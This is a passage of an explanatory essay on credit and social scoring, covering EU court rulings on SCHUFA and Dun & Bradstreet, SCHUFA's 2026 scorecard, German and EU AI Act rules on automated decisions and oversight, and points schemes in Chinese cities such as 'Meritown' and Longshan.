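On this reading, a loan officer's signature on every refusal wouldn't take the score outside Article 22, because the Court examined the calculation of the score, and no human took part in it.

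The ruling did not stop SCHUFA from scoring people. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to check whether Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act authorised the practice. They had serious doubts, because that section regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The ruling also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers behave. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank's officers investigate each case. SCHUFA has to calculate the score before either bank acts.

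The right to human intervention raises a further difficulty, because if SCHUFA makes the decision, the human who must intervene works for SCHUFA. That employee can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan, and is poorly placed to judge whether an applicant's new job or a relative's promise of help makes it safe. The loan officer is the one who could use such soft information.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

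In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU explained what information people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the agency had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and showed her a score indicating very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its obligations. CK went back to court in Vienna.

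The Vienna court's expert thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which the agency gave different facts the same value. He also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a whole year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

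A credit agency could tell an applicant for a phone contract that her score would have been 40 points higher if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one. She would learn more from this than from a page of formulas, but she would also need to know the phone company's cut-off to tell whether 40 more points would have got her the contract.

If the Vienna court confirms that the score the agency showed CK differed from the assessment behind her refusal, the agency must also explain why. Even a clear explanation would not help her if it described a score that nobody used.

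Trade secrets no longer justify a blanket refusal. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### How to prove that a lender deferred

The GDPR right to this explanation applies to automated decisions, so someone scored by SCHUFA must first show that a lender drew strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of lending practice. The Court did not examine any bank's records itself.

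The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often low scores and refusals coincide, which is weak evidence that banks defer to the score. People with very low scores often have heavy debts or recent defaults, and a bank that never saw the score might refuse most of them too. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's cut-off, who are otherwise almost alike. The table shows two imaginary banks.

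| Applicant's score | Refused by bank A | Refused by bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the cut-off | 97% | 97% |
| Just below the cut-off | 90% | 35% |
| Just above the cut-off | 20% | 30% |

Both banks almost always refuse people with very low scores. Falling just below the cut-off changes the outcome for about 70 in 100 applicants at bank A and about 5 in 100 at bank B, so bank A clearly draws strongly on the score.

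Bank B might still rely on the score without using a sharp cut-off, for instance by becoming gradually stricter as scores fall. An auditor could test this by giving the bank's officers copies of the same file with different scores. A refused applicant can't run this test, and neither can SCHUFA, because it doesn't have the bank's files.

Four people who sued SCHUFA faced this problem. In 2023 they asked it how it calculated their scores, and in 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden ordered it to reveal more, including how much the various factors counted. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned those orders because the Dresden judges had not established whether the claimants had suffered any disadvantage connected with their scores (Reuters, *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht*, 2026). The Dresden court must now examine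 that question.

The federal judges also made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. A commentary on the German site Netzpolitik, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. Several other regional courts had required more proof.

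The timing is very weak evidence of deference, because a bank that requests a score for every applicant will have one before every refusal, whether or not the score made any difference. The presumption is better understood as a way of deciding who bears the risk when nobody outside the bank can find out how it reached its decision.

Suppose that a bank refuses 100 people after receiving their scores, 60 because of the score and 40 because their income is too low. All 100 can show that the refusal came after the score. The presumption is right about 60 of them and wrong about 40. Without it, all 60 might fail to prove that the score was the reason, since they have no access to the bank's records. The presumption seems reasonable because an unnecessary explanation is a small burden for SCHUFA, while a person who never gets one may go on being refused because of a mistake in the file.

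*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* points out that SCHUFA can challenge the presumption. SCHUFA would presumably need evidence from the bank, such as a record that the applicant's income was below the bank's minimum. The article advises people to keep the refusal letter and to get a copy of their data from SCHUFA. The copy can show who received a score, when, and what it was.

SCHUFA welcomed the judgment, but the federal judges also found its 2023 replies to the claimants insufficient. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* describes those replies as tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, with a reference to further information online.

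The Netzpolitik commentary objects that people now have to suffer harm before they can examine the calculation. This is a serious drawback, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage would much rather find an error beforehand. It arises because the right depends on a decision having been made, and until a lender has acted, nobody has deferred to the score.

To avoid Article 22, a lender might overturn a few of the refusals that the score suggests, as evidence that it decides independently. That would be a poor reason to override the score, since overturning refusals at random tends to lose a lender money. An officer who reads every file closely and agrees with the score may be exercising more judgement than one who occasionally departs from it just to show independence.

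### Twelve criteria and a table of points

SCHUFA replaced the scoring method at issue while these cases were in the courts. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, reports that the score introduced on 17 March 2026 uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data. People can calculate the new score themselves by adding up points on a scorecard. SCHUFA gives the range as 100 to 999 points, although Mondaq and others give it as 0 to 999.

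The criteria for the SCHUFA score include past payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time at the current address, recent instalment loans and recent enquiries from companies. Savings and income aren't among them. One man told a consumer advice centre that he had scored 695 with more than €300,000 available and no debts.

The record of payment defaults is worth the most points of any published item. SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no default on file. Someone who has settled a default gets 100 points at first, 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA normally deletes the entry three years after settlement. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies only that one or more payment problems exist.

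The table uses the example of a woman with 850 points who misses a bill, ignores the reminders and later pays, while nothing else in her file changes.

| Stage | Points for payment record | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the default | 264 | 850 |
| Default unpaid | None | No score |
| Just settled | 100 | 686 |
| One year after settling | 135 | 721 |
| Two years after settling | 152 | 738 |
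| Entry deleted | 264 | 850 |

Expatica, a website for foreigners living abroad, puts the top band at 776 to 999 points, so she drops out of it, to 738, until SCHUFA deletes the entry. That day her score rises 112 points to 850, though she has done nothing. A loan officer who sees both scores is looking at the same borrower and should ask why the score changed.

The date of deletion therefore matters a good deal. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that SCHUFA may store settled defaults reported by its business customers for up to three years, as *Schufa darf jetzt doch Daten über beglichene Schulden sehr lange speichern* reports. The period can end after 18 months if no further negative entries appear. The woman's score would then return directly from 721 to 850 points halfway through the second year.

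Her unpaid default also raises a legal question, because the 2023 judgment concerns a probability value and SCHUFA sends no such value about her. If a bank automatically refuses everyone with an open default, the bank may be making an automated decision, but it is less clear that SCHUFA is making one.

Ordinary enquiries can lower a score almost as much as a default, or more. SCHUFA gives 99 points to people with at most one enquiry from outside the banking sector in the past 12 months, and none to people with four or more. Online shops can make such enquiries when someone buys on account. For current accounts and credit cards, SCHUFA gives 117 points to people with no enquiries or new contracts in 12 months and none to people with three or more, counting several within 28 days as one.

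Someone who goes from the maximum to the minimum on both loses 216 points, compared with the 164 lost by the woman who had just settled a default. A person can lose these 216 points while paying every bill on time. The weights may still be right, because a burst of applications may be a sign of money trouble, and the enquiries stop counting after a year.

vzbv reports that some people who contacted consumer advice centres between March and May 2026 complained of feeling forced to plan their conduct around the score, for example by staying with a provider when a cheaper one was available. Others' ratings had fallen from very good to middling when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed. One person asked whether living on credit for longer made him a better customer.

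vzbv warns that these selected complaints can't show how common such problems are. Some of the apparent downgrades may also come from new boundaries between the bands. The old score was a percentage, and SCHUFA says the two scales are not comparable. Still, the decision to keep an expensive contract is a clear example of adaptation that makes a person look more reliable but leaves them with less money.

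### What simplicity may have cost

A score with 12 criteria could be less accurate than one with 250, but it need not be, because many of the old variables may have overlapped. Several kinds of late payment, for instance, might all have identified the same people. SCHUFA gives no accuracy figure in its public explanation of the new score, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy was lost, if any.

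The imaginary lender in the first section had a model that caught 60 of the 100 applicants who would have defaulted. If the lender used a simpler score that refused just as many people but caught only 55 of the 100, it would earn 530 units instead of 560 and turn away five more people who would have repaid.

Better overrides might recover some of that loss, because a short table lets loan officers see where an applicant lost points and ask about it. Banks already combine the SCHUFA score with other data, so their own income records may make up for part of what the shorter table leaves out.

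SCHUFA could settle the question because it is running the old and new systems side by side. It could calculate both scores for the same people, wait two years and publish how often each score ranked a payer above a defaulter. It could also report the results separately for young people and recent immigrants, who have had less time to build up a history of accounts and cards.

Until a lender switches to the new score, an applicant could be looking at one score while the lender uses another, much as happened to CK in Austria. SCHUFA used to show consumers a general "base score" that differed from the industry-specific scores it sold to companies. It says both sides now see the same number. But BIIA, a trade body for business information firms, reported before the launch that only a few companies had switched, and dpa-AFX says SCHUFA plans to abolish the old score completely by the end of 2028.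 Applicants can ask the lender which score it received.

### The rules from November 2026

The doubts about Section 31 led German lawmakers to write a new legal basis for scoring. A first draft, in Bundestag papers from 2024, would have replaced Section 31 with a new Section 37a. Parliament passed the new section as part of a consumer credit law dated 12 May 2026, and it takes effect on 20 November 2026.

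Reuters reports that the law requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations even to people who haven't been refused a loan or tenancy. This is the most useful change for consumers, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage can ask in advance. The presumption about timing will matter less for credit scores, but it could help people refused because of other kinds of score, since Article 22 isn't limited to credit.

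The same law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), also requires a lender to tell a borrower clearly if it used automated processing of personal data to personalise a loan offer. This is a start, but the borrower would learn only that a machine helped to set the terms, not how closely the lender followed its output.

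A draft from February 2026 also banned all use of address data, and Bitkom (2026), the trade association of Germany's digital industry, objected. An address can stand in for income or ethnic origin, which is the obvious reason for a ban. Read strictly, though, the ban might also cover SCHUFA's criterion of how long someone has lived in the same place, which doesn't depend on where that place is.

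In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to use the contract exception, although a person refused credit would keep the right to a human review.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The Court of Justice asks whether a lender relied on a score, while the EU's AI Act is meant to ensure that people can avoid relying on one too much. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, but permits AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness and classes them as high-risk. Its duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

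Article 14 of the Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

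The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. A bank's machine-learned model clearly does this. It is more debatable whether a fixed table of 12 criteria does, even if a computer helped to find the weights. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise AI systems that banks use in their regulated business, under a law published in July in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026).

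The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that the duty of awareness will achieve much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they argue that the Act puts this duty mainly on a system's builder, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. They also question whether a regulator could enforce a duty to make people aware of something, and ask whether the law should have addressed the bias directly. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research.

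The findings on Skitka's students and the Polish clerks support much of this criticism. Training reduced only one of the students' two kinds of error, and the clerks often accepted results they already thought were wrong. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a bank's loan officers fewer files or change how the bank pays them.

A regulator could enforce a more concrete requirement, such as a regular test in which officers judge a sample of files before they see the score. The test should count how often seeing the score changes their judgment for the better as well as for the worse, because penalizing officers for agreeing with the score would encourage bad overrides. The test would not show whether reviewers remove discrimination, which they failed to do in the European Commission's experiment.

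### Whether an explanation helps people find mistakes

The right to an explanation that the Court recognised and SCHUFA's table of points rest on the assumption that people can use what they learn to challenge a wrong result. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested this in an online experiment published in 2025, *Credit where credit is due*. Participants were given different kinds of explanation and judged credit decisions that an algorithm had helped to make, some of which contained errors. The kind of explanation affected how well they judged the decisions, and the effect varied with the type of error.

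That result makes sense, because spotting an error in a person's data takes different knowledge from spotting an error in a formula. If SCHUFA tells a man that he has lived at his address for one year, he knows whether it should be six. If it tells him that moving lowered his score by 50 points, he can't tell whether 20 would have been right without the payment records of thousands of other people who moved.

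Even an obvious error in the data can be hard to correct. One person told a consumer advice centre in May 2026 that SCHUFA had the wrong record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for and sent an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. Others who asked why their score had changed received only a general description of the method.

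A right to an explanation is therefore most useful for finding wrong entries, provided that people can correct them cheaply and quickly. SCHUFA, its business customers and the authorities should look for wrong weights, since they can compare scores with what people later paid.

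## A Chinese city's points for civic conduct

Some Chinese city governments give residents points for good conduct and deduct them for bad conduct. Unlike SCHUFA's scores, which can be checked against what people later paid, these points don't forecast anything, so no later event could show whether a resident's total was right. The scheme that researchers have examined most closely is run by a city they call Meritown, a pseudonym.

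### Four kinds of scheme and no national score

China has no single score for each citizen, although many people outside the country believe that the government assigns one and that it decides whether someone can board a train or get a job. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, adds that an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan. "Social credit" is a label for several separate schemes, as the sociologist Chuncheng Liu argued in *Multiple Social Credit Systems in China* (2019).

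Liu later studied Meritown with Akos Rona-Tas, who also ran the comparison of three scoring methods on British borrowers. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises their paper, *Trusting by Numbers*, which divides the schemes into four kinds:

- blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law
- a government-run system of financial credit reports
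- commercial scores from technology companies, whose algorithms predict whether a customer is creditworthy
- city schemes that collect data on residents' behaviour and reward or punish them for it

The stories about travel bans mostly concern blacklists. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, courts keep a list of people and companies that have ignored a judgment, and restrict their luxury travel and expensive purchases until they settle the debt or fine. Someone gets onto this list because of a particular court case, and volunteering would not remove them.

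Liu and Rona-Tas count city schemes of the fourth kind in 19 of about 330 cities. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 local systems that score individuals, and Fu and Hou mention at least 62 local pilots. On any of these counts, most Chinese cities don't score their residents, but the three counts cover different things. Liu and Rona-Tas's category combines rewards with punishments, while many of the 56 systems advertise only rewards, and a few have no clear scoring method yet. Fu and Hou include schemes for companies and schemes that keep lists instead of scores.

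Where scores exist, they often serve more to reward residents than to punish them. Digital Asia Hub describes scores in Xiamen and Fuzhou that residents can use at hospitals and tourist sites, or when they pay school fees and borrow books. Chen and Grossklags report that cities typically offer parking discounts, library loans without a deposit and medical treatment before payment, and often mention no penalty for a low score. Meritown's scheme is much tougher. It tracks a wider range of conduct than any other in the country, so it shows how far a city has gone but is a poor guide to what most cities do.

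### How Meritown keeps the score

Meritown is a city of one million people in the north-east. Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from its 2019 scoring regulation, along with 45 other policy documents. They also observed three communities between 2019 and 2022 and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

Every adult starts with 1,000 points, which corresponds to grade A. The regulation contains 389 rules, of which 124 add points and 265 take them away, and the total places each person in one of eight grades from AAA to D. People with the top grade get benefits such as a discount on their heating bills. The police monitor people with the lowest. Some of the rules look like this:

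| Conduct | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ten hours of volunteering | +2 |
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| A drunk-driving conviction | Grade falls from AAA to B |

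Some of the information comes from bodies such as the traffic police and banks. For everyday matters such as how people dispose of rubbish, the city relies on reports from staff of village and residential committees.

This work can be low-tech. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, Gan followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a village in Rongcheng, another city known for its points. She walked round the village every day with pen and paper, wrote down what her neighbours had done for the community, and kept the forms in piles around her house.

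Meritown's program and the Authorizer's Assistant at American Express both apply rules that people wrote. But the American Express rules led to a judgement about whether a cardholder would pay, which a later payment could prove wrong. Meritown's program only converts reported deeds into points and adds them up. Its total can be wrong if someone reported a deed falsely or failed to report one. Otherwise, anyone who objects to the total is objecting to the rules.

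Meritown's residents can appeal against their scores online, so the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's objection in Boston Review (2018) that social credit has no appeal mechanism doesn't hold there. An appeal is most useful to somebody who never dumped the rubbish, or who volunteered and got no points, and less useful to a teacher who did work as a tutor but thinks tutoring should not affect the score.

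The important human judgement comes before the computer calculates anything. A committee member who sees a neighbour drop litter can report it or ignore it, and the neighbour's score will be correct under the rules either way. A count of overrides would not include this choice, just as it would not include the answers that Polish job-centre clerks entered.

### What the points add up to

Liu and Rona-Tas point out that 300 hours of volunteering earns 50 points, enough to cancel the penalty for abusing a family member. A resident who has done both is back at 1,000 points, level with a neighbour who has done neither. If a school used the scores to choose adults to help with its pupils, it could not tell these two people apart.

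The exact number of volunteer hours needed to cancel the penalty is uncertain. The Stanford summary also gives a rate of 2 points for every 10 hours of ordinary volunteering. At that rate, 300 hours would earn 60 points, and 250 hours would be enough to cancel the penalty. A cap or a sliding scale might explain the difference. The objection is the same for either number of hours, and the pandemic rules made the penalty even easier to cancel, since the 100 points for helping with disease control would offset two penalties for abuse.

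Facts can also offset each other on a credit scorecard. A long time in the same job might make up for a recent late payment. A lender can test this offset, because people with both facts in their files should default about as often as people with neither. If they default more often, the statistician has given one of the facts the wrong weight. Nobody can test Meritown's points this way, because there is no outcome that 250 hours of volunteering and one act of abuse are supposed to change by equal amounts.

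The individual penalties can reasonably be defended as incentives. A city may charge the same fine for illegal parking and for letting a dog off its lead without implying that the two are equally wrong. This defence doesn't work for the total, because a city that fines someone for parking does not refund the money when they give blood, or add up their fines to produce a grade that stays with them. Meritown adds everything up and presents the result as a measure of trustworthiness.

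In Gan's examples from the village in Rongcheng, Yang gave one man two points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop and another man 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. That is one point for every four hours of work or 100 yuan donated, which values an hour of a villager's labour at 25 yuan. Two other villagers got ten points each for their sons' service with the army in Tibet, as many as the first man would have got for 40 hours of work at the same rate.

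Meritown's regulation limits this kind of trading by listing 71 severe offences that lower a person's grade directly, regardless of their points. A drunk driver with a AAA grade drops to B at once. The designers evidently thought that points should not offset some conduct, so the list shows a good deal about what the city considers most serious.

### Petitioners, villagers and officials

Political offences make up the largest share of the severe offences, at 25%. Economic offences make up 20%, and moral or ethical offences 10%. Of the political offences, 67% involve petitioning, or asking the local government to act on a complaint. Petitioning is legal in China, though local officials often discourage it. If the 67% refers only to severe political offences, about 12 of the 71 severe offences concern petitioning, or one in six.

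A resident who complains about an official can fall a whole grade, even though the law allows the complaint. The city also awards points for reporting problems, so a complaint can raise or lower a person's standing depending on whether the authorities welcome it. A drop for this reason is weak evidence of whether the resident is honest or a good neighbour, and may mainly show that they have given the local government trouble.

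Most of the penalties add to punishments that already exist. Liu and Rona-Tas compared the rules with databases of Chinese law and found that 83% of the severe offences, and 66% of those that cost points, were already subject to legal sanctions. The rest extend the city's authority to conduct that the law does not punish. The points also take less account of intent and circumstances than the law does, and they are easier to change. When Meritown ran a campaign for civic engagement, officials added more rewards for volunteering, and during the pandemic they quickly wrote new rules about masks.

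The rules treat rural and urban residents differently. According to the Stanford summary, rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the reward opportunities, while urban residents face 12% of the penalties and get 48% of the reward opportunities. These figures make sense as shares of the rules aimed at particular groups. They can't be shares of all 389 rules, because 81% of the rewards and 67% of the penalties apply to everyone. If they are shares of the group-specific rules, the numbers of additional rules are roughly as follows.

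| | Penalties aimed at this group | Rewards aimed at this group |
|---|---|---|
| Rural residents | 24 | 1 |
| Urban residents | 10 | 11 |

A villager and a city dweller who behave equally well could then end up with different grades, because the villager has more ways to lose points and fewer ways to win them back. The size of the difference depends on how often officials apply each rule, since one penalty that committee staff report every week affects grades more than many that nobody uses.

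The city watches its own employees most closely. Government staff can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. They can also reach AAA more easily than ordinary residents, who have fewer ways to earn points and depend mostly on the small rewards for volunteering. Public servants must earn some bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they have been able to earn these only by volunteering.

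### Who collects points

A points scheme can change people's conduct only if they know about it and care. Fu and Hou report that participation in the government-run pilots was low and that many ordinary people in the pilot cities didn't know the schemes existed.

Meritown's public servants, by contrast, know the rules, and their careers depend on the points, so they have a strong reason to volunteer. If they volunteered more, that would be real adaptation, but it might involve little extra public spirit. If an office sends its staff to sweep a street every Friday and records the time as volunteering, the street gets cleaner and everyone qualifies for promotion, but the points give almost no indication of which sweepers care about the city.

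The largest body of evidence on who collects points comes from another northern city, which the researchers call Longshan. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a conference paper from August 2026, draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. Most residents take part occasionally through their local community, where scores are low. A small group with more resources takes part often and by several routes, including a city-level one where scores are much higher.

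The number of hours volunteered is supposed to determine which route a person's work counts towards, but the people running the scheme apply this rule flexibly. Who benefits depends on free time and good relations with the organisers. The *dama*, middle-aged and older women who have plenty of both, are the most active group and have the highest scores. Party members of working age, who are well connected but short of time, come second.

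The most telling case is the freelance or retired workers who clean and maintain the neighbourhoods. They have plenty of free time and have taken part repeatedly, yet their scores are close to zero, mainly because they have few connections to the people who run the scheme. An outsider who looked only at the scores would conclude that these workers contribute almost nothing to the community.

In Longshan, a resident who wants a higher score may gain more by getting to know the organisers than by doing more work. Adapting in this way makes the score less informative. A borrower who opens a second credit card to improve a credit score is doing something similar, but the lender can at least learn from later defaults that the extra card did not predict repayment.

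Published rules create other opportunities. Chen and Grossklags describe the fixed scale that Yiwu, a trading city in eastern China, uses to give points for charitable donations. The table applies the scale to some possible gifts.

| Donation (yuan) | Points | Cost per point (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 0 | – |
| 3,000 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 9,900 | 2 | 4,950 |
| 10,100 | 3 | 3,367 |

A donor who cares only about points will give exactly 3,000 yuan. If the city counts each gift separately, somebody with 12,000 yuan to give could split it into four gifts and earn eight points instead of three. A cleaner who gives 500 yuan from a small wage earns no points, although the gift may be a greater sacrifice.

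A city could hide its rules to prevent this. Chen and Grossklags suggest that some may do so deliberately, because people who don't know which actions lose them points may behave more cautiously in everything they do. Poland's labour ministry made a related argument when it refused to release how it scored its questionnaire. But if the rules are secret, residents can't tell whether an official has applied them correctly.

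Officials also adapt. Liu's doctoral dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, found that the data did not give the government the promised clearer view of society. Agencies collected data only from certain groups and for selected purposes, and officials' need to show that they were governing well shaped what they collected. The dissertation compares the resulting records to a zoo, a controlled environment that visitors shouldn't mistake for the wild. Residents kept disputing what the scores meant.

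The national government adds to this pressure by ranking the cities every month on a scale of 0 to 100. Chen and Grossklags report that the largest item, worth up to 28 points, is how well a city collects and protects credit data. Most of the index deals with companies, so it gives a mayor little direct reason to inflate residents' good deeds. But cities do earn points for having a lot of records, and any city that falsifies its materials faces a severe deduction, which suggests that the national authorities expect some to try.

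Nobody yet knows how much good conduct the points have added. The Longshan records show who took part, but many of the *dama* might have been organising their neighbours without the points. To measure the scheme's effect, a researcher would need to compare residents with similar people in a city without one.

### Guessing what a machine wants

Longshan's residents could learn from experience what earned points, but people who apply for a job through an automated system usually have to guess what it rewards. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse tested what people guess in twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, reported in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). People who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor.

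The participants were responding to their own assumption that an AI gives weight to analytical ability, and the effect shrank when the researchers challenged that assumption. So a score can change how people behave even when it has no published rules or the people being scored are wrong about how it works.

This could mislead an employer in a way that better statistics would not fix. A nurse who is unusually good at calming frightened patients might leave that out of her application because she thinks the computer will score her higher for logic. The employer would then reject her for lacking a quality she has. A model trained on applicants' answers to human interviewers would have a related problem, because applicants will answer differently when they know they are talking to a machine.

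The experiments are limited evidence about a city like Meritown. Describing oneself as analytical takes a few seconds, while earning 50 points from volunteering takes a resident hundreds of hours. People may readily change what they say to suit a score but change very little about how they live.

### What the national government has settled

In a report last updated in May 2022, MERICS said that pilots using points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had been discontinued or limited. But Chen and Grossklags still found dozens of personal scoring systems when they collected data in spring 2024. Meritown's rules date from 2019 and the fieldwork there ended in 2022, so some of the 389 may have changed since.

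On 31 March 2025, the Communist Party leadership and China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines containing 23 measures. ChoZan lists a unified national market and unified credit rules among the guidelines' aims. Unified rules could protect residents if they stopped cities from creating their own penalties for legal conduct such as petitioning, but they could also spread a bad rule nationwide.

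A national law would have more force than guidelines. The government published a draft for comment in November 2022, but NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as unenacted in January 2026.

In 2022, ten cities agreed to work towards recognising one another's scores, so that a resident with a high score in one could claim benefits in the others. Chen and Grossklags note that such a network could have many of the effects people fear from a single national score, even if nobody creates one. Connecting the scores would be hard in practice because they don't measure the same things. Changde, for example, gives 20 points for a donation to charity, while Yiwu gives two or three.

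Replacing the addition of points with a predictive model would be a larger change. Hangzhou may already have moved in this direction. Its score has more than five million registered users, and the city runs a big data laboratory to refine its undisclosed scoring method. Chen and Grossklags presume that the model is complex.

A predictive model needs an outcome to learn from, and in a city like Meritown or Longshan the obvious choice would be the existing record of good and bad deeds. In Longshan's record, the *dama* contribute a great deal and the maintenance workers almost nothing. If the city trained a model on it to predict which residents will contribute to their community, the model would learn to give workers like these a low score. It might then predict the city's future records very accurately, because the same organisers would go on recording the same people. An official who saw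 this success rate would be less likely than before to discover that the scores depended on personal connections.

### What the EU's ban covers

Chen and Grossklags contrast China's plans with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some kinds of social scoring. The ban has applied to both companies and governments since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

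The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. A score from such a system is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It is also illegal if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

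If a city used an AI system to rate families and refused one of them a nursery place because the father had several parking fines, the refusal would probably fail both tests. Parking has nothing to do with childcare, and losing a nursery place is a harsh penalty for parking offences.

Meritown's scheme also seems to have the features the ban targets. It tracks people for years and mixes data from unrelated parts of their lives, and people with the lowest grade get police attention. But the ban might not cover an identical scheme in Europe, because a program that only adds up points from a table of 389 human-written rules may not count as AI under the Act. The same doubt applies to SCHUFA's table. European privacy and discrimination law could still stop such a scheme, but a city that replaced the table with a learned model would more clearly breach the AI Act.

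Schemes that offer only rewards are also harder to fit into the ban, which applies only where someone is treated detrimentally. Chen and Grossklags mention an app that Bologna introduced in 2022 to reward residents for "virtuous behavior". A small discount for people who recycle does little harm to those who don't. But if the reward were a shorter wait for public housing, everyone else would wait longer, and it would be much harder to argue that the scheme treats nobody badly.

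Ordinary credit scoring usually falls outside the ban because it uses financial data for financial decisions. When a bank refuses a loan because the applicant missed payments on earlier loans, the refusal is related to the risk of default. According to the Act's recitals, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose.

The exception depends on how a company uses the score. A lender whose model marked applicants down for their friends' conduct, or for complaints they had made to the council, would struggle to justify doing so. A landlord or employer who relies on a credit score is already using it outside the setting it was built for, and would need a good reason to think that a missed card payment is relevant to whether someone will look after a flat or do a job well.
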